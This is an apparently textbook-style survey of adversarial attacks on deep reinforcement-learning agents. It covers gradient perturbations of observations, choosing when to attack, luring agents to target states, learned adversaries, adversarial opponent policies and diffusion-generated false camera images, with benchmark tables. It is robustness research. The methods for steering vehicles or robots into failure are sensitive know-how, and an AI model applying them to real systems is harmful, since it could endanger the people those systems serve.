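| Attack on a classifier | Attack on an agent |
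| --- | --- |
| Image x | Observation s |
| Correct label y | Action a* that the agent prefers for the unperturbed observation |
| Class probabilities | Action probabilities π(a given s) |
| One attack per image | A new attack at each time step |
| Success means a wrong label | Success means a lower return |

With these replacements, the cross-entropy loss becomes

L(s, a*) = −ln π(a* given s),

and FGSM again adds δ = ε·sign(∇sL). As in Kurakin and colleagues' remedy for label leaking, the network's own choice stands in for the label. If an agent's preferred action is a blunder, pushing it towards another action may help it.

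PGD carries over in the same way:

sₖ₊₁ = Clip(sₖ + α·sign(∇sL(sₖ, a*))).

The attacker chooses a* once, from the unperturbed observation. If the attacker chose it again at every step, the search would start pushing away from the new action as soon as the attack succeeded, and might return to the original action.

A deep Q-network (DQN) outputs Q-values instead of action probabilities, and its agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change to one pixel almost never alters which Q-value is highest, so the gradient of this choice with respect to the pixels is zero for nearly all inputs, as it was for the defences that rounded pixel values. Huang and colleagues therefore applied a softmax to the Q-values and attacked the resulting probabilities. They used the softmax only to compute the perturbation and did not change how the agent chose its actions.

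Suppose a network estimates Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and −5.0 for three actions. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.524, 0.474 and 0.001, so the slopes of the loss with respect to the Q-values are −0.476, 0.474 and 0.001. The attack lowers the first Q-value and raises the second, and gives almost no weight to the third.

The early attacks on agents mostly took a single gradient step. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) suggested in their survey, *Adversarial Examples*, that one-step attacks might be the only feasible kind in reinforcement learning, because an agent acts many times in an episode and the attacker needs a new perturbation each time. Faster hardware has weakened that argument. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) applies both FGSM and ℓ∞ PGD to the voltage readings of a Q-learning agent that helps run a power grid.

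### Four games and three norms

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained the agents with DQN, TRPO and A3C. TRPO improves a policy directly and limits how much each update can change it. A3C trains a policy together with a critic, using many copies of the game in parallel. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They averaged the return over ten episodes per agent.

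They also compared three norms (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1), with limits matched to a change of ε in every input number. An observation has 28,224 numbers, so at ε = 0.001 the ℓ2 perturbation could have a length of up to 0.001 × √28224 = 0.168. The changes in the ℓ1 perturbation could total 28.2, enough, for example, to turn 28 numbers from black to white. In one Pong frame, the ℓ1 attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed.

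All the agents were vulnerable. In many cases an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. The ℓ1 attack did the most damage for the same ε, though its changes are easier to see.

An ε of 0.001 is about a quarter of 1/255, the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary image file. Huang and colleagues point out that the perturbed observations become identical to the originals when stored with 8 bits per value. The attacker must therefore change the numbers inside the agent's software, after the image has been converted to decimals, and could not carry out the attack by tampering with the screen or the image file.

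Later results with PGD show that the agents' weakness did not depend on these tiny fractions. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked DQN agents with ten PGD steps at ε = 1/255. In Pong the agent's score fell from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. In Freeway it fell from 34 to 0.

### Attacks computed on another agent

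Researchers had reason to doubt that attacks would transfer between agents. Two classifiers usually learn from the same fixed dataset, but an agent collects its own data as it plays. Two agents that start from different random weights see different situations and might learn to rely on different features.

Huang and colleagues ran two tests of whether perturbations computed on one agent also harm another. In the first, the attacker knew the target's training algorithm and network architecture and computed the perturbations on another agent trained in the same way. In the second, the attacker used an agent trained with a different algorithm. The attacks became weaker as the attacker knew less, but even the cross-algorithm attacks significantly reduced the return in most games, especially at larger ε. With the ℓ1 norm, cross-algorithm attacks were nearly as harmful as white-box attacks in most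 combinations of game and algorithm.

### Choosing when to attack

An attacker who changes every frame does a lot of work and is easier to detect. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) studied how many frames an attack needs to change. They attacked a Pong agent trained with A3C, using FGSM perturbations of 0.001.

Perturbing only every tenth frame did little harm. But computing a perturbation on every tenth frame and also adding it to the next nine worked as well as computing a new one for each frame, so a perturbation can remain harmful while the picture changes. This also weakens the case for one-step attacks, because an attacker who computes a tenth as many perturbations can run ten PGD steps for each with the same amount of computation.

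Kos and Song then attacked only the frames where the critic's estimate of future reward was above 1.4, which in Pong tends to mean that the agent is about to score. This attack changed about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than attacking every tenth frame, which changed about 125.

A high expected reward does not always mean that the next action matters, however. If the Q-values are 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, the agent will do well whatever it chooses. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, instead looked at how strongly the agent prefers one action over another. They started from the problem

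minimise the return over b₁, …, b_L and δ₁, …, δ_L, subject to b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ,

where bₜ is 1 if the attacker perturbs step t and 0 otherwise, and Γ limits the number of attacks. An episode of L steps allows 2^L choices of when to attack, so they replaced the exact problem with a simple rule: attack when

c(s) = max over a of π(a given s) − min over a of π(a given s)

reaches a threshold. For a DQN they used a softmax of the Q-values. For Q-values of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8, c is only 0.07. For 1.0, 0.9 and −5.0 it is 0.52, so the rule favours attacking in the second situation, although its expected reward is lower.

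The rule identifies moments when a choice matters but is a poor measure of how much it matters. If the third Q-value were −50 instead of −5, c would still be about 0.52.

Lin and colleagues tested the rule on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. They computed each perturbation with Carlini and Wagner's optimisation method for classifiers, stopping once the largest change was below 0.007, or 1.8/255. On average, attacking 25% of the time steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them.

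He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, compared these early attacks on Breakout, a game in which the player breaks bricks with a ball. They limited the ℓ2 length of the perturbations and also included PPO, a successor to TRPO. The table gives average scores over ten runs. In the transfer tests, they computed the perturbations on a substitute agent.

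| Attack | DQN | A3C | TRPO | PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 355.8 | 384.5 | 415.6 | 426.6 |
| FGSM, white-box | 34.3 | 35.5 | 34.6 | 40.6 |
| Kos and Song, white-box | 31.5 | 32.5 | 38.8 | 38.4 |
| Lin, white-box | 57.7 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 44.4 |
| FGSM, transfer | 118.3 | 120.4 | 128.2 | 130.3 |
| Kos and Song, transfer | 88.5 | 90.3 | 92.3 | 95.4 |
| Lin, transfer | 68.3 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 69.2 |

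FGSM cut each agent's score by at least 90% when it used the agent's own gradients, and by 67% to 69% when it used a substitute's. Using the critic to choose which frames to attack barely weakened the white-box attack. Lin and colleagues' attack was the weakest of the three in the white-box test but the strongest in the transfer test. These results may have little to do with timing, because their original method also computes its perturbations differently.

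The training algorithm made almost no difference in these experiments. Huang and colleagues had found DQN agents more vulnerable than agents trained with other algorithms, especially to ℓ∞ attacks on Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Lin and colleagues also found DQN more vulnerable than A3C in most games, but not in Pong. Which algorithm gives the more robust agent seems to depend on the game and the attack.

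### Luring an agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also introduced the enchanting attack, which tries to steer an agent to a particular situation, as an attacker might steer a self-driving car into an obstacle. It needs a model that predicts future screen images from the current one and a sequence of actions. At each time step, the attacker does the following:

1. Sample 2,000 sequences of actions and predict the screen at the end of each.
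2. Keep the 400 whose final screens are closest to the target, sample new sequences similar to these, and repeat the selection several times.
3. Take the first action of the best sequence and compute a targeted perturbation that makes the agent choose it.
4. Let the agent act, observe the new screen and plan again.

Planning again at every step lets the attacker recover when a perturbation fails. To create targets without choosing them by hand, Lin and colleagues saved a game, played random actions, and used the resulting screen as the target. They restored the saved game before attacking. In three of the five games, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time for targets less than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

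The model of the game was therefore the limiting factor for the attack in those two games. An agent might also reach some of these targets by chance, and Lin and colleagues give no success rate for unattacked agents.

### A different action may cost nothing

The first section showed that changing an agent's action may do little harm, and sometimes it does none. Kos and Song found that the agent's six actions in Pong have only three different effects: moving the paddle up, moving it down and leaving it still. An attack that replaces one "up" action with another therefore changes the network's output without affecting the game.

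The untargeted loss can also favour the less harmful of two changes. With Q-values of 1.0, 0.9 and −5.0, switching from the first action to the second lowers the Q-value by 0.1 and switching to the third lowers it by 6.0, but the slope of the loss is 0.474 with respect to the second Q-value and 0.001 with respect to the third.

Changing the agent's action to any other and changing it to the worst one can require opposite changes to the same pixel. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the second Q-value at a rate of 1, lowers the third at a rate of 3 and leaves the first unchanged. The untargeted loss then rises at a rate of 0.474 × 1 − 0.001 × 3, or about 0.47, so FGSM brightens the pixel, whereas an attacker who wants the third action must darken it.

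Small losses can add up, which helps explain why the untargeted attacks of 2017 did so much damage. If an agent loses 0.1 at every attacked step and the discount factor is 0.99, its total discounted loss over a very long episode is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, more than from a single mistake that loses 6.0. An attacker with a small budget may also be unable to raise the third Q-value far enough, and the failed targeted attack then does less damage than a successful untargeted one.

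### Aiming at the worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, made the worst action the explicit goal. They define an adversarial attack as a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the action with the lowest Q-value, a_w. The attacker therefore has to minimise

J(s) = −ln π(a_w given s),

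which is the loss of a targeted classifier attack with the worst action as the chosen label. In the three-action example, J is 6.65 at the start, and its slopes with respect to the Q-values are 0.524, 0.474 and −0.999. Lowering J thus mainly raises the third Q-value.

Lin and colleagues had already tried to make the agent take the action it preferred least. For a DQN, this is the action with the lowest estimated value. A policy network's probabilities, however, measure only how likely the agent is to take each action, and the least likely action need not be the most harmful.

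Pattanaik and colleagues did not simply follow the gradient to the edge of the perturbation set. Their best attack combined it with a check at every candidate point:

1. Compute the gradient of J at the true observation and scale it to an ℓ2 length of 1.
2. Draw many random step lengths within the budget and move against the gradient by each of them.
3. For each resulting observation, find the action that the agent would take.
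4. Look up the Q-value of that action in the true state, and keep the observation that leads to the lowest one.

If no candidate perturbation makes the agent take the worst available action, the attacker still gets the worst action that any candidate produces. This check also prevents the attack from accepting a perturbation that helps the agent.

They compared this attack with three others on two small control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. The first tried random noise and applied the same check. The second followed the gradient of J for many steps, as PGD does, and used the final point. The third was the FGSM attack of Huang and colleagues. The attack with random step lengths reduced the reward most. Random noise came second, ahead of the multi-step search and FGSM.

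The result is weak evidence against PGD. The two most successful attacks checked their candidates against the Q-values and the multi-step search did not, which may explain the difference. The observations in these problems also consist of only four and two numbers, so random sampling can cover the space well. In Pong, where observations are images, Kos and Song found that random noise of up to 0.02 had little effect, while FGSM succeeded with much smaller changes.

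### Agents with continuous actions

A robot's action is usually a list of forces, so an attacker can't pick the worst one from a finite set. To attack such agents, Pattanaik and colleagues used the critic, which estimates the Q-value of any action, and changed the observation to lower Q(s, π(s)), where π(s) is the action the policy chooses.

Zhang and colleagues found a mistake in this formula. The observation s appears in it twice, and an attacker can change what the agent sees but not the true state. They therefore kept the true state s₀ fixed in the critic and moved only the policy's input. In the notation used for PGD, the corrected search is

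sₖ₊₁ = Π(sₖ − η·∇sQ(s₀, π(sₖ))),

where η is the step size and Π returns the observation to the perturbation set.

A made-up example shows how an attack on the uncorrected expression can help the agent. Let the state and action be single numbers, with Q(s, a) = 2s − a, π(s) = s and a true state of 0. The uncorrected expression is 2s − s = s, so an attacker who wants to lower it moves the observation down, say to −0.1. The agent then takes the action −0.1, which raises the value in the true state from 0 to 0.1. With the state in Q held at 0, the expression is −s, so the attacker moves the observation up to 0.1 and the value in the true state falls to −0.1.

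Zhang and colleagues reported that the corrected form worked better, but it still depends on the critic. If the critic is inaccurate or its gradient is masked, the search goes in a useless direction. Some algorithms, such as PPO, train a critic that rates states rather than actions. An attacker can then find an observation that the critic rates poorly, but it may not lead the agent to a bad action. On a simulated walking robot, this attack reduced a PPO agent's average reward from 4,620 to 4,589, a smaller drop than random noise caused (to 4,480). An attack with a separately trained critic that rated actions reduced it to 914.

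### Agents that remember earlier frames

The attacks of 2017 and 2018 computed each perturbation only for the current decision. The agents they targeted mostly chose actions from a few recent frames, so a successful perturbation affected the next action directly. Many newer agents also carry an internal state from one step to the next. DreamerV3, for example, learns a model of its environment and keeps a running summary of what it has seen.

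Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked DreamerV3 agents with ε = 24/255, three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. On a simulated walking task, PGD on every pixel of each frame lowered the average reward only from 952 to 832. On Pong, a 2025 variant of PGD that targets the agent's action probabilities lowered the score from 21 to 19, whereas the DQN agent of Zhang and colleagues had lost every point at 1/255. The two Pong results are not directly comparable, because the attack on DreamerV3 began only at step 200 of 1,000. Another frame-by-frame attack, which pushes the agent's action as far as possible from its original choice, lowered DreamerV3's Pong score to 7 but hardly affected the walker.

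Wang and colleagues argue that the internal state dilutes perturbations that change abruptly from frame to frame. Their attack collects 600 PGD perturbations and finds the 32 directions that best describe them. During play, it searches only among combinations of these directions and smooths the result over time. The attack reduced the walker's reward to 704 and the Pong score to 3. With 32 random directions instead, the walker still earned 887. Removing the smoothing made almost no difference to the reward. The gain thus came mainly from using directions that had already proved harmful on other frames, which fits Kos and Song's earlier finding that a perturbation can keep working for several frames.

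## Attacks planned over whole episodes, 2020 to 2026

In most attacks from 2017 and 2018, the attacker chose each perturbation for its effect on the agent's next action. This can do less harm over a whole episode than planning ahead, because a small mistake now may lead the agent to a state where the next perturbation does far more harm. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues, who also corrected the critic attack described in the previous section, published a formal model of choosing perturbations over a whole episode.

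### A decision process with an adversary

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual model of a reinforcement-learning task. It consists of states, actions, rewards R, a discount factor γ and the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The state-adversarial version, or SA-MDP, adds an adversary that picks a state ŝ from a perturbation set B(s) for each state s. The agent sees ŝ instead of s when it chooses an action, but the reward and the next state still depend on the true state s. In most of the experiments below, B(s) is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around s.

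For an agent with a fixed policy π, the worst adversary satisfies a Bellman equation, the standard recursive formula for expected return:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a given ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ given s, a)·[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

V(s) is the agent's expected return from s if the adversary attacks as harmfully as possible now and at every later step. The false state ŝ appears only as the policy's input.

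In a task with few states, a program can solve the equation iteratively. It starts with V = 0 everywhere, computes the right-hand side for each state, uses the results as the new V, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 an error of 100 falls below 1 within 459 rounds. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a worst adversary exists for every fixed policy and never needs to act at random. They assume that the adversary follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state, as in the earlier step-by-step attacks.

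### Three states and no best policy

Finding the best policy against such an adversary is much harder. Zhang and colleagues show this with an example that has three states, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and two actions. "Stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" takes it from S₁ to S₂, from S₂ to S₃ or from S₃ back to S₁. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving out of S₁ or for staying in S₂ or S₃, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show the agent any of the three states. The table gives the expected return from each starting state under the worst attack.

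| Policy | From S₁ | From S₂ | From S₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move in S₁, stay in S₂ and S₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random, 50:50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attack, the first policy is optimal and earns 100 from every state. But the adversary can show the agent S₂ when it is in S₁, and S₁ when it is in any other state, so the agent always takes the wrong action. The same attack works against every deterministic policy that stays in some states and moves in others. The random policy ignores its observation, so the adversary cannot affect it. Under attack, every deterministic policy does worse than the random one from at least one of the three states.

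The random policy is not the best either, because always staying earns twice as much from S₂ and S₃. An optimal policy, in the usual sense of one that no other policy beats from any state, would have to earn 100 from S₂ and S₃ and at least 50 from S₁. To earn 100 from S₂ and S₃, the agent must stay there whatever it sees, including S₁, because the adversary can show it S₁ in either state. But a policy that always stays earns 0 from S₁, so no optimal policy exists.

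The agent's designer then has to decide which starting states matter. If the agent started in each state equally often, it would average 66.7 by always staying and 50 by choosing at random. If it always started in S₁, always staying would earn 0 and choosing at random would still earn 50.

### A perturbation that helps the agent

The Bellman equation also explains why PGD can be a weak attack on an agent even when PGD finds the best perturbation for the attack's objective. For example, a delivery robot at a fork can take a wide road (action A) or a shorter path along a cliff (action B).

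| Action | Expected return if attacks stop now | Expected return if attacks continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, wide road | 10 | 9 |
| B, cliff path | 10.5 | 0 |

Without an attack, the robot takes the cliff path, because its value of 10.5 is higher than the wide road's 10. An attacker can use the robot's ordinary critic to find the action with the lowest Q-value, as Pattanaik and colleagues did. This critic has learned from episodes without attacks, so its Q-values are the figures in the middle column, and the attacker forces the robot onto the wide road. The robot then earns 9 under further attacks. If the attacker had left this one observation unchanged, the robot would have taken the cliff path and earned 0 under further attacks.

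An attack that pushes the agent away from its preferred action has the same flaw. More PGD steps and restarts would only force action A more reliably. The attacker needs the Q-values in the last column, which already include the effect of later attacks. With those, a separate search at each step would be enough, because the minimum in the Bellman equation is also taken one state at a time.

### Maximal action difference

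Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks for agents with continuous actions, such as robots. Neither relies on the critic from the agent's training, which the previous section showed can be a poor guide. The first, maximal action difference (MAD), uses no estimate of reward at all and looks for the observation that changes the action most. If the policy outputs a mean action μ(s) plus normally distributed noise with a fixed covariance matrix Σ, the attacker tries to

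maximise (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)) over ŝ in B(s).

When the noise is independent for each joint of the robot, this is the sum of each joint's squared change divided by its noise variance. A change of 0.2 adds 4 to the sum for a joint with a variance of 0.01, and 1 for a joint with a variance of 0.04.

As in TRADES, the gradient is zero at the unperturbed input, so the search needs some randomness to move away from it. Zhang and colleagues start at the true state and add random noise to the gradient before each sign step, though a random starting point in the ball would also work. For example, if μ(s) = 2s, the variance is 1 and the true state is 0, the attacker maximises 4ŝ², whose slope is 8ŝ. The slope is 0 at the true state, but once noise has moved ŝ to 0.01, it is 0.08, and following the gradient moves ŝ towards the upper edge of the ball.

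MAD is simple to run, but the largest change in action isn't necessarily the most harmful one. A robot may recover from a large error in one joint but fall over after a small error in another.

### Robust Sarsa

The second attack, robust Sarsa, trains a new critic for the purpose. The attacker records the agent acting without interference and fits Q to the recordings with Sarsa, an older algorithm for estimating the value of a fixed policy. For each recorded step, the estimate Q(s, a) should match the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. If the reward is 1, the next estimate is 50 and γ is 0.99, the target is 50.5, so a current estimate of 48 is too low by 2.5. The critic's loss is

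sum over steps of { [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ·max over â near a of [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]² }.

The second part penalises the critic for large changes in its estimate when the action changes only slightly, because such changes would make its gradient misdirect the attack. The attacker then uses the resulting critic in the corrected search from the previous section.

The penalty usually makes the attack much stronger. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the attack reduced an ordinary PPO agent's reward to 779 with the penalty and 2,757 without it. On Walker2d, the walking robot from the previous section, the reward under attack was 914 with the penalty and 2,225 without it. On Humanoid, however, the attack was stronger without the penalty, reducing the reward to 716 instead of 1,036.

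Here, "robust" refers only to small changes in the action. The recordings contain no attacks, so the new critic estimates what happens if the attacks stop. It would therefore still send the delivery robot down the wide road.

### An adversary that learns by trial and error

For an attacker facing a fixed agent, the agent is just another part of the environment. The attacker observes the true state, chooses a perturbation and receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed. This is an ordinary MDP, so ordinary reinforcement learning can solve it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, turned this idea into an attack:

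1. A neural network, the adversary, reads the true state s and outputs a perturbation.
2. A program adds the perturbation to s and clips the result to the ℓ∞ ball.
3. The agent acts on the altered observation, and the environment returns a reward r and the next state.
4. The program records −r as the adversary's reward.
5. After a batch of such steps, PPO updates the adversary's weights.

At the fork, this adversary would earn −9 by forcing the wide road and 0 by allowing the cliff path, so over many episodes it would learn to leave the robot alone until the robot reached the cliff. It also needs no gradients from the agent, so it can treat the agent as a black box.

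The attack can succeed even when the agent contains no neural network. Zhang and colleagues computed an exact optimal policy for a small grid with a target worth 1 and traps worth −1. The adversary could make the agent believe it was in a neighbouring square. The right sequence of these errors made the agent walk into a trap repeatedly and never reach the target. A better image-recognition network would not fix this, because the policy takes routes that are safe only if the agent knows its exact position.

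The theory guarantees the worst possible attack only if the learning algorithm finds the best adversary. An algorithm that uses neural networks may not find it, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks.

### A director and an actor

The learned adversary has to choose a value for every number in the observation. A robot's observation may contain only 17 numbers, but those of the Atari agents tested by Huang and colleagues contained 28,224, far too many to explore by trial and error. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the task between two components. A director, trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the agent's behaviour should change. An actor then uses the agent's gradients to find a perturbation that produces this change.

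The director has a much smaller problem to solve, because an Atari game has at most 18 actions. If the agent always takes its highest-rated action, the director names a target action â, and the actor tries to

maximise π(â given ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a given ŝ), over ŝ in B(s).

This is a targeted attack like those used on classifiers, with the target chosen for its effect on the rest of the episode. For a robot with continuous actions, the actor minimizes the distance between the agent's action and the target.

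If the agent draws its action at random from a list of probabilities, the director instead gives a direction in which to change the list. For example, if the probabilities of three actions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the direction (−1, 0, 1) means shifting probability from the first action to the third. The actor shifts as much as the ball allows, perhaps to 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. Going as far as possible makes sense because the expected return from this choice changes at a constant rate along a straight line of probabilities, so it is lowest at one end.

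Sun and colleagues proved that an optimal director, paired with an actor that solves its part exactly, forms a worst-case adversary for the agent. In their experiments, the actor only approximates its solution with one FGSM step, and they note that PGD could improve the approximation.

### Damage on the same tasks

The table compares the attacks on four simulated robots controlled by ordinary PPO agents. Its figures are averages over 50 episodes. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner, and Ant has four legs. The observations are mostly joint positions and speeds, rescaled to similar ranges, and ε applies to the rescaled numbers. The figures for the critic attack come from Zhang and colleagues, and the rest come from Sun and colleagues.

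| Attack | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,167 | 4,472 | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 3,007 | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Ordinary critic | 1,464 | 3,424 | 5,761 | 4,934 |
| MAD | 1,410 | 2,869 | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1,336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned adversary | 636 | 1,086 | −660 | −872 |
| Director and actor | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2,580 |

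At ε = 0.15, the same Ant agent loses 13% of its reward when the attack uses the ordinary critic, almost stops moving under robust Sarsa, and runs the wrong way and earns a negative reward under the learned adversary. The perturbation set is the same in all three cases, so testing only with the ordinary critic would underestimate the agent's vulnerability.

Planning explains only part of the improvement. On Hopper and Walker2d, replacing MAD with robust Sarsa lowered the reward far more than replacing robust Sarsa with the learned adversary, although robust Sarsa doesn't account for later attacks. A good estimate of which actions are harmful is therefore useful even without a plan. On HalfCheetah and Ant, the learned adversary lowered the reward by over 1,100 points more than robust Sarsa did. Zhang and colleagues report the lowest reward from many settings for both robust Sarsa and the learned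 adversary, which gives these two attacks some advantage over the simpler ones.

The director and actor did the most damage on three of the four robots, but the learned adversary did more on HalfCheetah. Their lead was largest on Ant, whose observation has 111 numbers, compared with 11 for Hopper and 17 for the other two.

On Atari games, where observations are images, the learned adversary hardly worked. Sun and colleagues trained it for as many steps as the director. The table shows average scores for DQN agents over 1,000 episodes.

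| Attack | Boxing, ε = 0.001 | Pong, ε = 0.0002 | RoadRunner, ε = 0.0005 | Freeway, ε = 0.0003 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96 | 21 | 46,278 | 34 |
| Away from preferred action | 53 | −10 | 17,012 | 12 |
| Towards lowest Q-value | 88 | 14 | 5,765 | 15 |
| MAD | 95 | 15 | 36,074 | 22 |
| Learned adversary | 94 | 20 | 43,615 | 34 |
| Director and actor | 19 | −21 | 0 | 9 |

In Pong, ten-step PGD had made one DQN agent lose every point at a budget of 1/255. The director and actor did the same to another DQN agent at about a twentieth of that budget. The simple attack of Huang and colleagues, which pushes the agent away from its preferred action, was the second strongest in three of these four games. In Freeway it came within three points of the planned attack, so planning matters much more in some games than in others.

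### What each attacker must know

All these attackers must read the true observation and replace it before the agent acts. Their other requirements differ, and an outsider could not always carry out the strongest attack.

| Attack | Agent's gradients | Other information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Away from preferred action | Yes | None |
| Ordinary critic | Yes | The critic from the agent's training |
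| MAD | Yes | None |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | Recordings of unattacked episodes, with rewards |
| Learned adversary | No | Many practice episodes under attack, with rewards |
| Director and actor | Yes | Many practice episodes under attack, with rewards |

The learned adversary needs the least inside knowledge, but it must attack the same agent many times before it becomes effective. An outsider could rarely do this unnoticed without a copy of the agent and a simulator. The agent's own developers have the agent, a simulator and the gradients, so they have little reason to test only with MAD or the ordinary critic.

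### What a 2026 benchmark tests

Standard software lags behind research on planned attacks. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a library and benchmark for attacks on agents, includes FGSM, ten-step PGD and JSMA, which changes only the few most influential numbers in an observation. None of these three attacks takes later steps into account.

The benchmark uses two environments: LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task in which the agent observes 8 numbers, and Highway, a driving task in which it observes 25. Besides DQN and PPO, the benchmark includes SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions. Mohan and colleagues measured the return at five budgets from 0 to 0.05 and divided the area under the return curve by the area for an unattacked agent. A score of 1 means no loss on average across the budgets.

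| Environment | Agent | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LunarLander | DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander | SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway | DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
| Highway | PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway | SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

SAC's scores are not comparable with the others because the library limits perturbations by the ℓ2 norm for agents with continuous actions and by the ℓ∞ norm for the rest.

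FGSM harmed the DQN agent in LunarLander more than PGD did. This would be a warning sign of gradient masking in a classifier, but it can have a simpler cause in an agent, because a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean a lower return. The library's default of ten steps of ε/10, the same as in Tao and colleagues' ImageNet test, also leaves PGD no extra steps to make up for a change of direction.

The attacks raised the return of the PPO agent in LunarLander. Mohan and colleagues do not count this as robustness, because the agent had learned the task badly and steering it away from its preferred action sometimes helped.

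In Highway, three short-sighted attacks left the agents' scores at or near 1, but the agents might still be vulnerable to a learned adversary. In Boxing, MAD left the score at 95 out of 96, while the director and actor cut it to 19 with the same ε. The Highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 in every test, even behind input filters that sharply lowered other agents' scores. An agent that takes the same action whatever it sees would produce this result.

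### An opponent instead of a perturbation

Few attackers can directly change the inputs to an agent's network, but many could act where the agent can observe them. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studies attackers who can only act as another player in the same environment. They don't alter the victim's observations, so there is no perturbation for ε to bound. The attacker uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent against a victim with a fixed policy, in simulated zero-sum games between two robots.

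The trained opponents beat their victims without becoming good players. Their movements gave the victim unusual observations, which drove the activity inside its network far from the normal range. Gleave and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the opponent's position from the victim. The attack then stopped working, although the opponent moved as before. An opponent that won through ordinary skill would have kept its advantage. Victims were more vulnerable when they observed an opponent with many joints than when they faced the simpler Ant robot.

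Opponents in such contests can also push and block, so physical contact might still play a part. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rules out contact. A robot must carry two boxes to a cart while a simulated human stays on the other side of a road that neither may cross. The human can influence the robot only by being seen. For each of five separately trained robots, the experiment trained three simulated humans for 800,000 steps to lower the robot's reward. In one episode, the human loitered near a corner and the robot froze.

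An ℓ∞ test gives little information about this kind of failure. A person who walks to a corner changes the position reported to the robot by far more than any usual ε, yet the observation is accurate and the robot's task hasn't changed.

### Perturbations linked through time

The SA-MDP lets the adversary choose a new point in the ball at every step. With ε = 0.15, a position reading could be 0.15 too high at one step and 0.15 too low at the next. A simple check would detect such a jump, and a faulty sensor would rarely produce one. An additional limit can restrict how much the perturbation changes between steps. With a limit of 0.01 per step, for example, moving from one edge of the ball to the other takes 30 steps.

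When each perturbation restricts the next one, the attacker is weaker but more realistic, and planning becomes more important. Liang and colleagues linked perturbations across pairs of consecutive steps in this way while keeping the norm bound. In 2024 Zouitine and colleagues applied a limit across time steps to attacks on the environment's own behaviour, where allowing a new worst case at every step tends to produce overcautious agents. Illusory attacks go further and require the whole sequence of false observations to be statistically indistinguishable from a normal one, but this has not scaled to images.

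### Realistic but false images

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that an attacker limited to an ℓ∞ ball can barely change what an image shows. When they ran PGD with ε = 15/255 on images from a simulated car's front camera, the noise was easy to see, but the pedestrians on the crossing were still visible. Defences that clean the image with a diffusion model can remove such noise and recover the original scene.

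Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to create the false image. The attacker first trains the model on normal episodes to generate the next frame from the preceding ones. During the attack, two signals guide the generation, one towards images that lead the agent to an action with a low Q-value in the true state, and the other towards images that a separate network scores as realistic. SHIFT has two versions, and the car drives on under both. One follows the true history but removes the pedestrians from the crossing. The other generates a consistent sequence in which the car has already passed the crossing.

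SHIFT broke the defences that Sun and colleagues tested and reduced total reward by more than half in several environments. The attacker needs a lot of information, including the true state at every step, the agent's policy and its defences. SHIFT also relies on ordinary Q-values, so an attacker using it could make the same mistake as the attacker at the fork.

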